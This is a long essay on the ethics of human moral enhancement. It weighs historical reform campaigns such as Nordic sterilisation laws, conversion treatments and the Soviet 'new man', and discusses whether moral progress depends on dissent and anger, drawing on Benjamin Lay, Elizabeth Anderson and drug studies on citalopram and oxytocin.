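Between 1929 and 1938, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland and Iceland all passed laws that let doctors sterilise people whom the state did not want to have children. Doctors had performed as many as 170,000 operations by the mid-1970s, the great majority on women, according to nordics.info's *Eugenics in the Nordic countries*. About 63,000 took place in Sweden. Wennerberg, in *Sterilization and Propaganda*, complains that much of the foreign press reported all of these as forced. Zylberman (2008), in *The Doers of Good*, considers about half of them imposed. Some of those patients were minors or lived in institutions. Others agreed because they wanted to leave an institution, needed permission for an abortion or feared losing their children.

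Eugenicists hoped that sterilisation would improve the character of later generations, because they believed that mental disability and much misconduct were hereditary. The operation itself did not change anybody's character. Officials called victims "feeble-minded", "rebellious" and "mixed race", among other labels, according to Euronews' *How did Sweden sterilise up to 30,000 people against their will* (2023). BioEdge recounts that the first file the historian Maija Runcis read in the Swedish archives concerned a 13-year-old girl whose pastor had complained that she did not pay enough attention.

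Many supporters of these laws considered themselves progressive. Alva and Gunnar Myrdal proposed sterilising the "unfit" in a 1934 book. *The Myrdals' Eugenicist Roots* says the book has long been viewed as the founding document of the Swedish welfare state. A historian quoted by BioEdge says that every Swedish party except the Communists supported the policy. Zylberman says that feminists and temperance campaigners backed sterilisation even more strongly than the socialists did. Karl Evang, who directed Norway's public health service, held views close to "reform eugenics", whose supporters rejected Nazi racial doctrine but still wanted to limit who had children. He condemned German racial hygiene in 1934, yet after the war he encouraged doctors to sterilise people for social reasons. By 1954 he was alarmed by how many women without disabilities were having the operation.

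Sterilisation was a weak tool for changing a population's heredity. Zylberman notes that from the 1920s many eugenicists knew that most of the genes they blamed for mental disability were recessive, meaning that they affect only people who inherit them from both parents. Healthy carriers therefore pass them on. Suppose such a gene makes up a share $q$ of all copies in a population that mates at random. If doctors sterilise every affected person before he or she has children, the share after $n$ generations is

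$$q_n=\frac{q}{1+nq}.$$

For a condition that affects 1 person in 10,000, the gene's frequency, $q$, is 1%. After ten generations of selection, or about 250 years, the condition would still affect 1 person in 12,100. Some eugenicists concluded that selection should be stricter. If they had been able to identify carriers or alter embryos, they could have removed the gene almost at once. So the policy was permanent for the people it sterilised but probably had little effect on the heredity of later generations, mainly because the method was poor.

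Swedish opinion eventually turned against the policy. After newspaper articles in 1997 caused a scandal, the state paid 175,000 crowns each to almost 1,600 people, according to the Eugenics Archive. The practice had died out decades earlier, for reasons that are less clear. Zylberman finds that the exposure of Nazi crimes had only a small effect. Studies of twins in Finland and Norway in 1963 and 1964 cast doubt on the leading theory of how schizophrenia is inherited, and around the same time individual rights gained importance in politics. Zylberman leaves open which of these mattered more. Both explanations depend on psychiatrists and politicians who could still change their minds.

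### Treatments for homosexuality

Sex between men was illegal in England until 1967. *'Queer' treatments* notes that doctors could classify homosexuality as a mental illness until 1992. The mathematician Alan Turing was convicted of gross indecency in 1952 and accepted hormone treatment instead of prison. Psychologists later turned to aversion therapy, which tries to make a person associate a desire with something unpleasant.

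For *Treatments of homosexuality in Britain since the 1950s* (2004), King, Smith and Bartlett interviewed 30 professionals who had developed or given such treatments, nearly all of them psychiatrists or psychologists. In one version, the patient looked at pictures that began with attractive men and ended with attractive women, and he had to pull a lever to avoid electric shocks. One psychologist said he had never thought about the morality of the work and was "effectively a technician". The professionals rarely questioned the assumption that same-sex attraction was abnormal, and most had first met gay people as patients. Most later changed their minds, and several felt guilty about what they had done. A small minority still thought homosexuality was an illness.

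Smith, Bartlett and King (2004) interviewed 29 former patients for a companion study. Most remained distressed to some degree, but many had found happiness in same-sex relationships, which was possible because the treatment had failed. An effective, permanent treatment would have removed their desire for such relationships, and some patients might even have been grateful. It would also have left fewer openly gay people whose lives could show their doctors that nothing was wrong with being gay.

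Some supporters of enhancement have raised this danger themselves. In *Brave New Love*, Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu (2014) warn that research on love and sexual orientation might one day make "high-tech" conversion therapy possible. They call for legal safeguards to protect children, but think that in rare cases an adult might be permitted to undergo it under strict conditions.

Cruder methods are already in use. Brian Earp's post *"Treating" homosexuality in minors* describes Omer Bonne, a psychiatrist in Jerusalem who used to refuse to treat homosexuality because it was not a medical problem. Over the years he saw ultra-Orthodox patients become depressed because their desires put them in conflict with their community, and he began to prescribe drugs that suppress those desires. Vierra and Earp (2015) explain in *Born this way* that such drugs reduce all sexual desire and cannot change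 its direction.

The central example in the 2014 article is also an Orthodox student whose attraction to men interferes with his religious goals. Delmas (2014), in *Three Harms of "Conversion" Therapy*, replies that merely having the option would harm gay people. Relatives and clergy would press them to convert, and anyone who refused would have to justify it. Each individual in a hostile society might also sensibly choose conversion, but those who remained gay would then face more stigma. If Delmas is right, a mistaken norm could become entrenched without any state programme, through choices people made for understandable reasons.

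### Temperance and the Soviet "new man"

The temperance movement wanted people to be sober and self-controlled, and many of its members thought this required giving up alcohol entirely. It won national prohibition in Norway from 1916 to 1927, in Finland from 1919 to 1931 and in the United States from 1920 to 1933. Zylberman reports that prohibitionists made up two thirds of the parliament that passed Sweden's 1913 law on the compulsory treatment of alcoholics. Officials later used some of that law's criteria, such as dangerousness, to choose candidates for sterilisation.

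Opinion on temperance is still divided. Few people in these countries now think that a glass of wine is immoral, but the campaigners were right that drink ruined many families, and doctors have since found more evidence that alcohol damages health. In the late 1940s Danish researchers introduced disulfiram, which makes people feel ill if they drink while taking it. A permanent version, given to everyone in 1920, would have prevented much violence and disease. It would also have forced people to give up a harmless pleasure and, for some, part of a religious ceremony. But people could still have argued about whether drinking was wrong, so the drug would have made the mistake permanent mainly in their conduct and less in their beliefs.

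The Soviet government set out to create a new kind of person. In *Literature and Revolution* (1924), Leon Trotsky predicted that people would use artificial selection and psychological training on themselves until the average person reached the level of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx. In practice the state relied on schools, youth organisations, propaganda and fear. Its official heroes included Pavlik Morozov, a boy said to have denounced his father to the authorities and to have been murdered by relatives in 1932.

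In 1961 the Communist Party adopted the twelve principles of its "Moral Code of the Builder of Communism". Almost any school today would endorse several of them, such as honesty, mutual help, respect within the family and opposition to racial hatred. Others demanded devotion to the communist cause and an uncompromising attitude to its enemies. A treatment that instilled the whole code would have made the good traits permanent, along with a loyalty that made it hard to notice what the party was doing wrong. Combined with that loyalty, even the good traits could have served the party, for example by making honest citizens reliable informers.

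### Skinner, Clark and the proposals of 1971

In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), the psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that belief in an inner, autonomous self was holding back a technology of behaviour that humanity needed to survive. He wanted to change people's surroundings so that good behaviour brought rewards, and he had little interest in their motives. He thought a culture should keep testing its own practices, so in principle the people designing those surroundings could correct their mistakes. But the people whose behaviour they shaped might have had little say. American prisons and hospitals used behaviour modification on inmates and patients until public protest and official investigations ended many of these programmes during the 1970s.

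The psychologist Kenneth Clark made a proposal that sounds much more like present-day moral enhancement. His research on the effects of racial segregation had helped persuade the US Supreme Court to ban it in schools. In his 1971 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, he argued that religion, philosophy, law and education could no longer contain human cruelty by themselves in a world with nuclear weapons. He hoped that biochemical treatment would strengthen love, kindness and empathy. In a passage that an interviewer later read back to him (Columbia University Libraries, *Kenneth Clark*, 2006), he proposed requiring everyone who held or sought power to take the "earliest perfected form" of such a treatment.

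Clark recalled press clippings from all over the world, about 90% of them negative. Time's *A Pill for Peace* asked how anyone dispensing the drugs could tell the drive that makes a leader from the drive that leads to violence, and who would control the people dispensing them. It also reported the view of another psychologist, Karl Pribram, that wars are usually started by rational people, so there is more need to change the assumptions of whole cultures than the minds of leaders.

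Clark's critics objected to his means far more than to his aim. Hardly anyone now wants crueller leaders, so the episode is weak evidence that people were wrong about which traits to strengthen. It does show that a drug's exact effects matter a great deal. A treatment that removed a president's hostility might also have made him slower to resist an aggressor. Requiring the treatment for office would also have excluded anyone who disagreed with the prescribers.

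### Campaigns whose aims have lasted

Other campaigns to reform character had aims that most people still approve of. The Bands of Mercy, which began in Britain in 1875 and spread to the United States in 1882, had children promise to be kind to animals. Their founders copied the idea from the Bands of Hope, in which children promised not to drink. The two movements shared methods, and often supporters, but fewer people today would endorse the promise not to drink.

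UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and culture, was founded in 1945 on the idea that wars begin in people's minds. From 1950 it published statements and booklets against racial prejudice. The South African government objected to this work and left the organisation in 1956. A lasting treatment that weakened racial aversion would have made permanent a change that almost everyone now considers an improvement. Douglas also chose racial aversion as his target in 2008.

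| Programme | Target | Supporters at the time | How most people judge the target now | What a lasting treatment would have fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic sterilisation, 1929–1977 | Supposedly hereditary disability and misconduct | Most parties in Sweden, many doctors, feminists, teetotallers | Wrong | A narrower range of people in later generations |
| Treatment of homosexuality in Britain, mainly 1950s–1970s | Attraction to one's own sex | Courts, some psychiatrists and psychologists | Wrong | Heterosexuality, with fewer people to question the norm |
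| Temperance, 19th and early 20th centuries | Drinking and lack of self-control | Churches, women's organisations, many legislators | Partly right | An aversion to alcohol |
| Soviet "new man", 1920s–1980s | Selfishness, disloyalty to the cause | Communist Party | Partly right | Mutual help, together with loyalty to the party |
| Skinner's technology of behaviour, 1971 | Behaviour that endangers a culture's survival | Some psychologists and institutions | Too vague to judge | Whatever habits the designers rewarded |
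| Clark's drugs for leaders, 1971 | Destructive use of power | Clark and few others | Right, though the means were not | Less hostility in leaders, perhaps less resolve |
| Bands of Mercy, from 1875 | Cruelty to animals | Schools, churches, animal charities | Right | Greater sensitivity to animals' suffering |
| UNESCO campaign, from 1950 | Racial prejudice | Many scientists, teachers and governments | Right | Weaker racial aversion |

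### How far past errors predict present ones

The eight cases in the table are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate an error rate. Writers on enhancement keep returning to eugenics because it went so badly, whereas few people remember the Bands of Mercy. When a campaign succeeds, its aim also comes to seem like ordinary decency, and people forget that anyone campaigned for it. A list of famous programmes therefore probably overrepresents failures.

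Another bias works in the opposite direction. A campaign that changes everybody's values will look good afterwards whether or not it was right, because the people judging it have inherited those values. If an effective conversion drug had reached every clinic in 1955, a table like this one might now list it as a success. We can list only the errors that somebody later recognised, so every list may be missing some.

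Even an excellent record of past reform would give a defender of permanent enhancement little support. Under the earlier illustrative figures for long-lasting errors, she needed the chance of error to be below about 2%. If $n$ independent programmes had all turned out well, the highest error rate compatible with that record, at the usual 95% confidence level, would be roughly $3/n$. She would therefore need about 150 successes without a failure to get below 2%, but there have been fewer independent programmes than that, and some of them failed. So she has to argue either that people are now better at choosing targets or that her target belongs to a class with a much better record than reform in general.

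Some evidence suggests that people have become better at choosing. According to nordics.info, the sterilisation laws provoked little moral debate before 1945. But Clark's proposal met strong opposition within days, and Earp and colleagues discussed the misuse of conversion technology before it existed. Research on people now usually needs consent and independent review, and gay people can answer those who call them ill.

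But the eugenicists also had much of what people trust today, including elected parliaments, expert commissions and, on Zylberman's account, a sound grasp of population genetics. They could use genetics to work out how slowly sterilisation would take effect, but not whether a disabled woman was entitled to have children. They also heard objections and learned little from them. Zylberman reports that 40% of Swedish requests for sterilisation between 1947 and 1958 failed because the people concerned, or their families, firmly resisted. Officials gave way in these cases but kept the policy. Present methods are likely to be weakest in similar cases, where those harmed cannot speak for themselves or are given little weight when they do. Animals, future generations and people with severe cognitive disabilities are obvious candidates.

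The defender also argues that broad traits age better than specific ones, and the cases give this some support. Kindness to animals and opposition to racial hatred still look good, while most people do not see heterosexuality, abstinence from alcohol or devotion to a particular party as moral requirements. The Soviet code allows a comparison because one government endorsed broad and narrow aims at the same time, and the broad ones have mostly aged better.

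A reformer can describe almost any narrow target in broad terms. A psychologist in 1965 could have said that he was teaching self-control, and a eugenicist that he was promoting responsible parenthood. Whether a target is narrow depends on the treatment's effect, so a drug that reduces attraction to men has a narrow target even if the doctor says it is for self-control.

Choosing a broad trait is also not enough, since obedience is broad and even general sympathy can mislead. Zylberman writes that many humanists thought sterilisation was a kindness because it spared people a lifetime in an institution, and Bonne prescribed his drugs because his patients were miserable. Stronger sympathy might not have stopped either practice, but it would not have kept later doctors from seeing the harm. A lasting change in whom people could love, or in whom they obeyed, might have kept those doctors from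 seeing it.

The cases suggest, more specifically, that later generations approve more of traits that make people notice suffering than of traits that single out a group or lead people to defer to an authority. Since this rule comes from the same few cases it explains, it needs an independent test. A historian could take a random sample of the virtues that school textbooks recommended in 1900, ask one group of readers to sort them into these kinds without knowing the hypothesis, and ask another group how good each seems today. Random sampling would avoid choosing cases for their notoriety, but the second group would still judge by the values it had inherited.

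## Whether moral progress needs dissent, anger and nonconformity

A school textbook of 1900 would probably have praised modesty and an even temper, yet some of the first people to attack slavery had neither. Critics of enhancement can use such cases to argue, more specifically, that if reformers often had traits their contemporaries thought bad, an enhancer of their day might have treated those traits and prevented their reforms.

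Showing that reformers had to be difficult people is much harder than showing that some of them were. Many difficult people have reformed nothing, and we mostly remember the ones who turned out to be right.

### Benjamin Lay

Benjamin Lay, an English Quaker born in 1682, kept a shop in Barbados, where he saw an enslaved man kill himself to escape another whipping. Smithsonian magazine's *The “Quaker Comet” Was the Greatest Abolitionist You’ve Never Heard Of* reports that other Quakers complained about his character long before he became famous. When his London congregation certified in 1717 that he was free to marry, it added that he failed to stay "low and humble in his mind" and spoke up too zealously in meetings, where he was accusing people of greed. Two English congregations expelled him.

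In 1732 Lay moved to Philadelphia, where most Quakers owned slaves. One winter Sunday he stood outside the meetinghouse with a bare leg in the snow. When Quakers urged him not to make himself ill, he told them that they pitied him but not the half-clothed slaves in their fields. He interrupted slave owners whenever they tried to speak, until the elders appointed guards to keep him out. In September 1738 he came to the Yearly Meeting with a military uniform under his greatcoat, ran a sword through a hollow book containing a bladder of red juice, and spattered the slave owners with the fake blood. The Quakers disowned him. According to Quakers in the World's *Benjamin Lay*, the Yearly Meeting took out newspaper advertisements to distance itself from his views.

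If those elders had been able to prescribe a moral enhancement, they would surely have prescribed one for Lay. It could have made him humbler and more peaceable without changing his opinions. Both traits were Quaker virtues, and most people still admire them. A treated Lay might have gone on believing that slavery was a sin and submitted a courteous essay on it to the Board of Overseers, which vetted Quaker publications and had already objected to one antislavery book. In fact, Lay bypassed the board and took his manuscript to Benjamin Franklin, who printed it.

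Whether Lay's behaviour helped is uncertain. According to Smithsonian magazine, his first biographer, the physician Benjamin Rush, believed that people were so indifferent to slavery that only a man with Lay's harsh and stormy temper could have woken them. Rush was an abolitionist himself and could not test this. In 1758, twenty years after the protest, the Yearly Meeting began a process to discipline and eventually disown members who traded in slaves, though it let Quakers own slaves for another 18 years. By 1758, John Woolman had spent years visiting slaveholding Quakers and reasoning with them gently. Bryn Mawr College's *Benjamin Lay* describes the two men's tactics as a stark contrast.

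Modern experiments suggest that Lay could have repelled nearly everyone he met and still have helped Woolman. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found across six experiments with 3,399 participants that extreme protest reduced support for the movement behind it. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found, with 2,772 participants, that a movement's moderate faction gained support when another faction used radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. These were online studies of present-day causes, so they show a possible mechanism but do not establish what happened in Pennsylvania.

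The elders' reaction also fits a known pattern. In *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (2008), Monin, Sawyer and Marquez had participants watch somebody refuse to do a task with racist overtones. Uninvolved observers tended to like the person who refused. People who had just done the task did not, because the refusal implied criticism of them. So people who take part in a wrong are likely to judge the character of its critics too harshly. In a society where nearly everyone takes part, those people would decide which traits to treat.

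### Elizabeth Anderson on how British opinion changed

HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how quickly British opinion on the slave trade changed after a small group of London activists began campaigning in the late 1780s. Within a few years Britain was full of antislavery pamphlets, sermons and pictures, and people of every class and church were boycotting slave-grown sugar. John Newton, the slave-ship captain who later wrote "Amazing Grace", was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade while he worked in it. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

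The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asks how we can tell that a change in moral norms was progress without assuming that our present view is right. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she proposes looking at how the change came about. If people changed their norms because something reduced their bias, or because they tried a new way of living and learned from it, we have a reason to trust the result.

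Anderson is most concerned with the bias of the powerful, who can impose rules that suit them and then mistake other people's obedience for consent. She thinks argument alone rarely corrects this bias. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she describes American slaveholders who wrote many volumes claiming that slaves were happier than free workers in the North. The best evidence against them was that enslaved people kept escaping north, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. Anderson uses "contention" for the ways people complain about the rules imposed on them, demand new ones, and disrupt the working of the old ones. On her view, every escape or broken tool was moral evidence, since it showed slaveholders that somebody did not accept their rules.

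Contention was more organised in Britain. Anderson (2014), in *Interview by Simon Cushing*, credits British abolitionists with essentially inventing the social movement, with local chapters, petitions, slogans and publicity tours. Recovered Histories' *Anti-Slavery Movement* describes how Thomas Clarkson collected handcuffs, leg irons and thumbscrews from the slave ports to display at public meetings. It also records more than 300 petitions to Parliament from England and 187 from Scotland. In 1787 Ottobah Cugoano, who had been enslaved, published the first major African contribution to the campaign.

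The influence of enslaved and formerly enslaved people on British opinion varied by period. Animal Charity Evaluators, which has studied the British campaign for lessons, argues that before Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807, their role in Britain was limited to a few writers and speakers such as Cugoano and Olaudah Equiano. It adds that opponents of abolition invoked slave uprisings far more often than supporters did. But in the later campaign to free those already enslaved, abolitionists cited revolts to justify their demands, according to Gelien Matthews, a historian quoted in History Today's *‘Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries’*.

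Anderson's account probably understates what argument can do. If the victims of a wrong always had to resist before anyone corrected it, nobody would have passed laws to protect animals or small children. One of her own examples also only partly supports her account. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, describes William Henry Brisbane, a slaveholding Baptist minister in South Carolina who edited a proslavery paper. In 1835 a chapter in a philosophy textbook shook him, and he found he could not refute it without giving up his republican principles. He went on defending slavery at first, but later became an abolitionist and freed people he had enslaved.

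Even a weaker version of Anderson's account bears on enhancement. Schaefer takes from Mill the idea that dissenting opinions expose error. If Anderson is right, a society also needs people who will refuse to cooperate, including people whose refusal looks like insolence or theft to those in charge. Planters would have counted many of enslaved people's acts of resistance as antisocial behaviour. A treatment that made people less willing to resist could remove this way of exposing error, even if it left their opinions unchanged.

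Anderson says that social movements are not inherently progressive, and suggests asking whether a particular movement counteracts the biases of the powerful. But someone has to decide who the powerful are, and many reactionary movements also believe they are fighting an elite.

### Whether anger reveals injustice or distorts it

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan defends anger in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018). Her opponents often tell oppressed people that anger will only harm their cause. Srinivasan replies that this leaves open whether the anger is *apt*, meaning that it responds to a real moral violation and is in proportion to it. A woman whose employer cheats her may do better to stay calm, but the cheating still gives her a reason to be angry. Srinivasan thinks apt anger is a way of appreciating injustice, similar to the way we appreciate beauty. A person can know from a guidebook that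 a painting is beautiful, but she appreciates its beauty only when she feels it. When apt anger would make things worse, victims of injustice have to choose between responding fittingly and protecting themselves. Srinivasan calls this a further wrong done to them, an "affective injustice".

Martha Nussbaum argues against anger in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016). She claims that ordinary anger includes a wish, however faint, for the wrongdoer to suffer. If the angry person thinks this suffering will make up for her loss, she is engaging in magical thinking, because hurting a murderer does not bring back the dead. If she sees the wrong as a blow to her standing, humiliating the wrongdoer may restore her relative position, but she is caring too much about status. Nussbaum makes an exception for what she calls Transition-Anger, whose whole content is that something is outrageous and must not happen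 again. Her model is Martin Luther King, who described America's broken promise to black citizens as a bad cheque, a debt that people can demand be paid without wanting the debtor to suffer.

Part of the disagreement between Srinivasan and Nussbaum is about what anger is. Srinivasan doubts that it must include a wish for revenge, since an angry person may only want the wrongdoer to recognise what he did. If so, much of what she defends resembles Nussbaum's Transition-Anger. The remaining dispute is over how often real anger takes that form, and whether people could lose the vengeful kind and still notice wrongs as quickly.

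Nussbaum wants people to turn their anger into something better by reflection, so they need to feel it first. She allows that anger can alert people to a wrong and move them to act. A treatment that reduced all anger would reduce the kind she praises in King along with the vengeful kind, and no known drug reduces only the vengeful kind.

### What makes people join a protest

Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008), in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, combined 182 results on why people take part in petitions, demonstrations and other collective action. A sense that one's group is being treated unjustly, a belief that the group can change things, and identification with the group each correlated with collective action at about 0.35. Measures of injustice that included feelings such as anger or resentment predicted action better than measures of perceived unfairness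 alone.

A correlation of 0.35 means that a sense of injustice accounts for about 12% of the differences between people, so it is one influence among several. Many of the studies also measured people's stated willingness to act, which is easier than acting. A larger synthesis by Agostini and van Zomeren (2021), *Toward a Comprehensive and Potentially Cross-Cultural Model of Why People Engage in Collective Action*, covered 403 samples and more than 120,000 people. It again found a role for injustice, and found that moral conviction was about as important. Someone who lost much of her anger might therefore still protest out of conviction.

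Anger also seems to lead to milder protest than its reputation suggests. In *Explaining Radical Group Behavior* (2011), Tausch, Becker and colleagues studied German students opposed to tuition fees, and Muslims in India and Britain. Anger was associated with support for ordinary protest, while support for violence was more closely associated with contempt and the feeling that nothing else would work. Moral enhancement meant to reduce political violence might therefore do better to target contempt than anger.

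These studies measured *perceived* injustice, which can rest on a false belief. Many of the people who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, for example, sincerely believed that the election had been stolen.

### Citalopram and unfair offers

Citalopram is a common antidepressant that increases serotonin activity. In *Serotonin Selectively Influences Moral Judgment and Behavior through Effects on Harm Aversion* (2010), Crockett, Clark and colleagues gave about two dozen healthy volunteers single doses of citalopram, atomoxetine and a placebo in separate sessions. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which.

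The volunteers played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. People often reject very unequal offers, even though this costs them money. The volunteers rejected fewer unfair offers when they were on citalopram. They were also more likely to judge it wrong to harm one person directly to save several others. Crockett and colleagues attribute both results to a greater reluctance to cause harm, since rejecting an offer hurts the person who made it.

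Most advocates of moral enhancement would welcome a greater reluctance to harm people, but this reluctance apparently also made the volunteers more willing to accept unfairness. Rejecting an unfair offer is somewhat like joining a boycott, since in both cases people give something up to put pressure on someone else.

The comparison has limits. Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers in the Ultimatum Game Is No Evidence of Strong Reciprocity*, found that people who rejected unfair offers were no more cooperative or generous in other games. Participants' explanations suggested that they rejected offers to avoid accepting an inferior position. Nussbaum would see this as the concern with status that she criticises. But an enslaved man who refused an inferior position was right to be concerned with his status.

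The evidence that serotonin affects reactions to unfairness is suggestive but thin. An earlier experiment by Crockett and colleagues, *Serotonin Modulates Behavioral Reactions to Unfairness* (2008), temporarily lowered serotonin in 20 volunteers, who then rejected unfair offers more often. A larger study in 2015 gave 89 people citalopram or a placebo and found that those on the drug would pay more to spare themselves or a stranger electric shocks. This supports the view that citalopram makes people more averse to harm, but the study did not test how they responded to unfair treatment. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2010 ultimatum experiment with a large sample. A single dose can also affect people differently from months of treatment. Millions of people take drugs of this type every day, and there is no good evidence that the drugs make them less inclined to protest.

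### Oxytocin, conformity and group loyalty

Two well-known experiments suggested that oxytocin, once the favourite candidate for moral enhancement, would make people follow and favour their own group. In *The Herding Hormone* (2012), Stallen, De Dreu and colleagues divided about 70 men into artificial groups and gave them a nasal dose of oxytocin or a placebo. The men saw how members of their own group and of another group had supposedly rated the attractiveness of unfamiliar symbols, then rated the symbols themselves. When the two groups disagreed, men given oxytocin moved towards their own group's ratings, while men given the placebo showed no such preference.

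*The Neuropeptide Oxytocin Regulates Parochial Altruism in Intergroup Conflict Among Humans* (De Dreu, Greer and colleagues, 2010) reports three placebo-controlled experiments, also on men. In the first, each of about 50 men could keep some money, put it in a pool that benefited his own group, or put it in a pool that benefited his group and also took money from a rival group. Oxytocin made the men give more to their own group but not spend more on hurting the rivals. In the third experiment, men on oxytocin cooperated less with the other group when it could seriously harm their own. De Dreu and colleagues concluded that oxytocin promotes defence but not attack.

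Later experiments agree that oxytocin can affect behaviour in groups but disagree about how:

| Original finding | Later experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oxytocin increases conformity to one's own group only | Huang, Kendrick and colleagues (2015), *Oxytocin Enhances Implicit Social Conformity to Both In-Group and Out-Group Opinions* | More conformity to both groups |
| Oxytocin increases generosity to one's own group only | Israel, Weisel and colleagues (2012), *Oxytocin, but Not Vasopressin, Increases Both Parochial and Universal Altruism* | More generosity to one's own group and to a wider one |
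| Oxytocin promotes defence but not attack | Zhang, Gross and colleagues (2019), *Oxytocin Promotes Coordinated Out-Group Attack*, with 480 men | Smaller contributions to attacks, but better-timed and more profitable ones |

Small samples are also a problem across the whole field. In *Statistical and Methodological Considerations for the Interpretation of Intranasal Oxytocin Studies* (2016), Walum, Waldman and Young estimated that the typical experiment on healthy people had only about a 16% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose researchers test 100 possible effects, of which 20 are real. At that rate, they will detect about three of the real ones. With the usual 5% threshold, they will also get about four false positives from the other 80, so more than half of their positive findings will be wrong. Conforming when rating symbols is also very different from staying silent about slavery.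 The experiments on conformity and group loyalty are therefore a reason to check for such side effects, but they do not establish that oxytocin has them.

### Righteous majorities

An enhancement could also strengthen people's convictions. In *Neuroethics and the Possible Types of Moral Enhancement* (2012), the philosopher John Shook worries that people with a stronger sense of righteousness might become a majority that makes everyone else conform. On this account, dissenters would still exist, but the majority would be less willing to tolerate them.

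Research on moral conviction gives the worry some support. In *Moral Conviction* (2005), Skitka, Bauman and Sargis found that people who saw an issue in moral terms wanted more distance from those who disagreed with them than people with equally strong but non-moral opinions did. But conviction also helps people resist group pressure. In *Opposing Torture* (2012), Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka found that students with a strong moral objection to torture were less likely to give way when the rest of a group seemed to favour it.

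Lay had both tendencies. He defied every meeting he joined, and he also demanded that the Quakers expel all slaveholders, which they eventually did. In the reform of 1758, a righteous majority enforced conformity by threatening to disown members who traded in slaves. Stronger righteousness would have helped the elders expel Lay in 1738 and helped the reformers expel slave traders twenty years later. Whether it helps correct moral errors depends largely on what the majority already believes, so it is a poor trait to strengthen if the enhancer might share the majority's errors.

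### Sympathetic dissenters and angry mobs

Defenders of enhancement can reply that sympathy produces dissenters too. Ralph Sandiford, Lay's predecessor in Philadelphia, published his attack on slavery over the objection of the Overseers, and Lay called Sandiford a "very tender hearted Man". Woolman was known for his gentleness. Lay's fury grew out of the suffering he had seen in Barbados. If more Quakers had been as moved by suffering as these three were, more of them might have spoken up, and Lay might not have needed to protest so dramatically.

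This is plausible, and it suggests that sympathy and anger often work together. *Assessing a New Dimension of Empathy* (Vitaglione and Barnett, 2003) measured people's tendency to become angry on behalf of someone who has been hurt, and found that it predicted a desire both to help the victim and to punish the person responsible. A treatment that increased sympathy but blunted anger might produce people who comfort victims and leave the wrongdoer alone. Sandiford's story also suggests that a tender-hearted critic may see a wrong sooner than others do but be less able to bear how they treat him for pointing it out. He left the city partly to escape his enemies and died at forty in great distress, which Lay blamed on persecution by Quaker leaders.

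Anger has defended old wrongs at least as often as it has attacked them. In May 1838, a century after Lay's protest, abolitionists in Philadelphia opened Pennsylvania Hall for public meetings. A mob burned it down three days later. A drug that calmed everyone in the city would have calmed the mob as well as the abolitionists. Where most people are on the wrong side, such a drug might calm more opponents of reform than supporters.

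But people who benefit from the existing rules depend less on anger. The Quaker elders of 1738 could have Lay carried out of the meeting, condemn his book and end his membership without anger because they controlled the procedures, and Lay had no procedure he could use against them. A general reduction in anger would deprive excluded people of one of their few means of seeking change, while the powerful would keep most of their means of resisting it.

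Before anyone proposes a large programme, researchers could test whether an enhancer makes people less likely to dissent. Trials of possible enhancers usually measure generosity, honesty or aggression, but they could also count how many participants refuse when an experimenter asks them to apply an obviously unfair rule to a stranger. A drug that made people kinder but less likely to refuse would be dangerous to give to a whole population.

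## What a uniform enhancement would do to moral variation

A trial that counted refusals would measure an average, such as how much less often people refused on the drug than on a placebo. But the first people to challenge an accepted practice are usually far from average, and the number of such people in a society depends on how widely its members differ as well as on what is typical.

Suppose four villagers score 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a test of sympathy, for an average of 5. A treatment that adds one point to every score raises the average to 6 and leaves the differences between the villagers unchanged, with scores ranging from 3 to 9. Another treatment might work only on the less sympathetic, raising the two lowest scores to 5. The average is again 6, but the scores range only from 5 to 8.

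Existing drugs can narrow or widen the spread. Gyngell and Easteal, in *Cognitive Diversity and Moral Enhancement*, give the example of drugs that mimic dopamine, which markedly improve working memory in people who start with a poor one but do much less for high performers. Caffeine speeds up reactions, but people's genes affect how strongly it works. Gyngell and Easteal expect a strong dose to widen the spread of reaction times, because some of the fastest people would gain a lot and some of the slowest would gain little.

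Nobody knows which pattern a moral enhancer would follow. A programme that treats only defects, such as callousness or prejudice, would narrow the spread of moral traits by design. That need not remove any useful dissenters, since it can make the most callous people less callous without changing the most sympathetic. The danger is greater if a treatment also moves the most sympathetic people towards the average.

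### Why a programme against catastrophe would have to reach everyone

Sparrow (2014), in *Egalitarianism and moral bioenhancement*, argues that moral enhancement could do what Persson and Savulescu want only if a whole society received it. Would-be terrorists are among the people least likely to volunteer. With climate change, the problem is that someone who expects few others to take the treatment sees no point in taking it, while someone who expects nearly everyone to take it can leave the effort to them. A voluntary programme would therefore need the solidarity it was supposed to create. Sparrow thinks that in practice a government would have to do something like put drugs in the drinking water, spray cities with oxytocin or genetically modify the next generation. Persson and Savulescu had already accepted part of this in 2008, when they wrote, as quoted by Specker and colleagues, that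 safe moral enhancements should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water".

Giving everyone the same treatment would not make them morally alike. Sparrow points out that people would respond to different degrees, and some perhaps not at all. Gyngell and Easteal add that even vaccination programmes almost never reach everybody. Those who went untreated would probably include many who distrust the government, so some dissenters would remain.

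People who didn't respond well to the treatment might not have much influence. Sparrow worries that those who did would seem to deserve more say in political decisions. If they got it, the people who governed could become more alike even if the population stayed varied.

### A hundred people and a boycott

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how much variation in a trait can matter. He defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of other people who must do something before she will do it too. His main example is a riot, but he applies the same reasoning to strikes, voting and the adoption of inventions.

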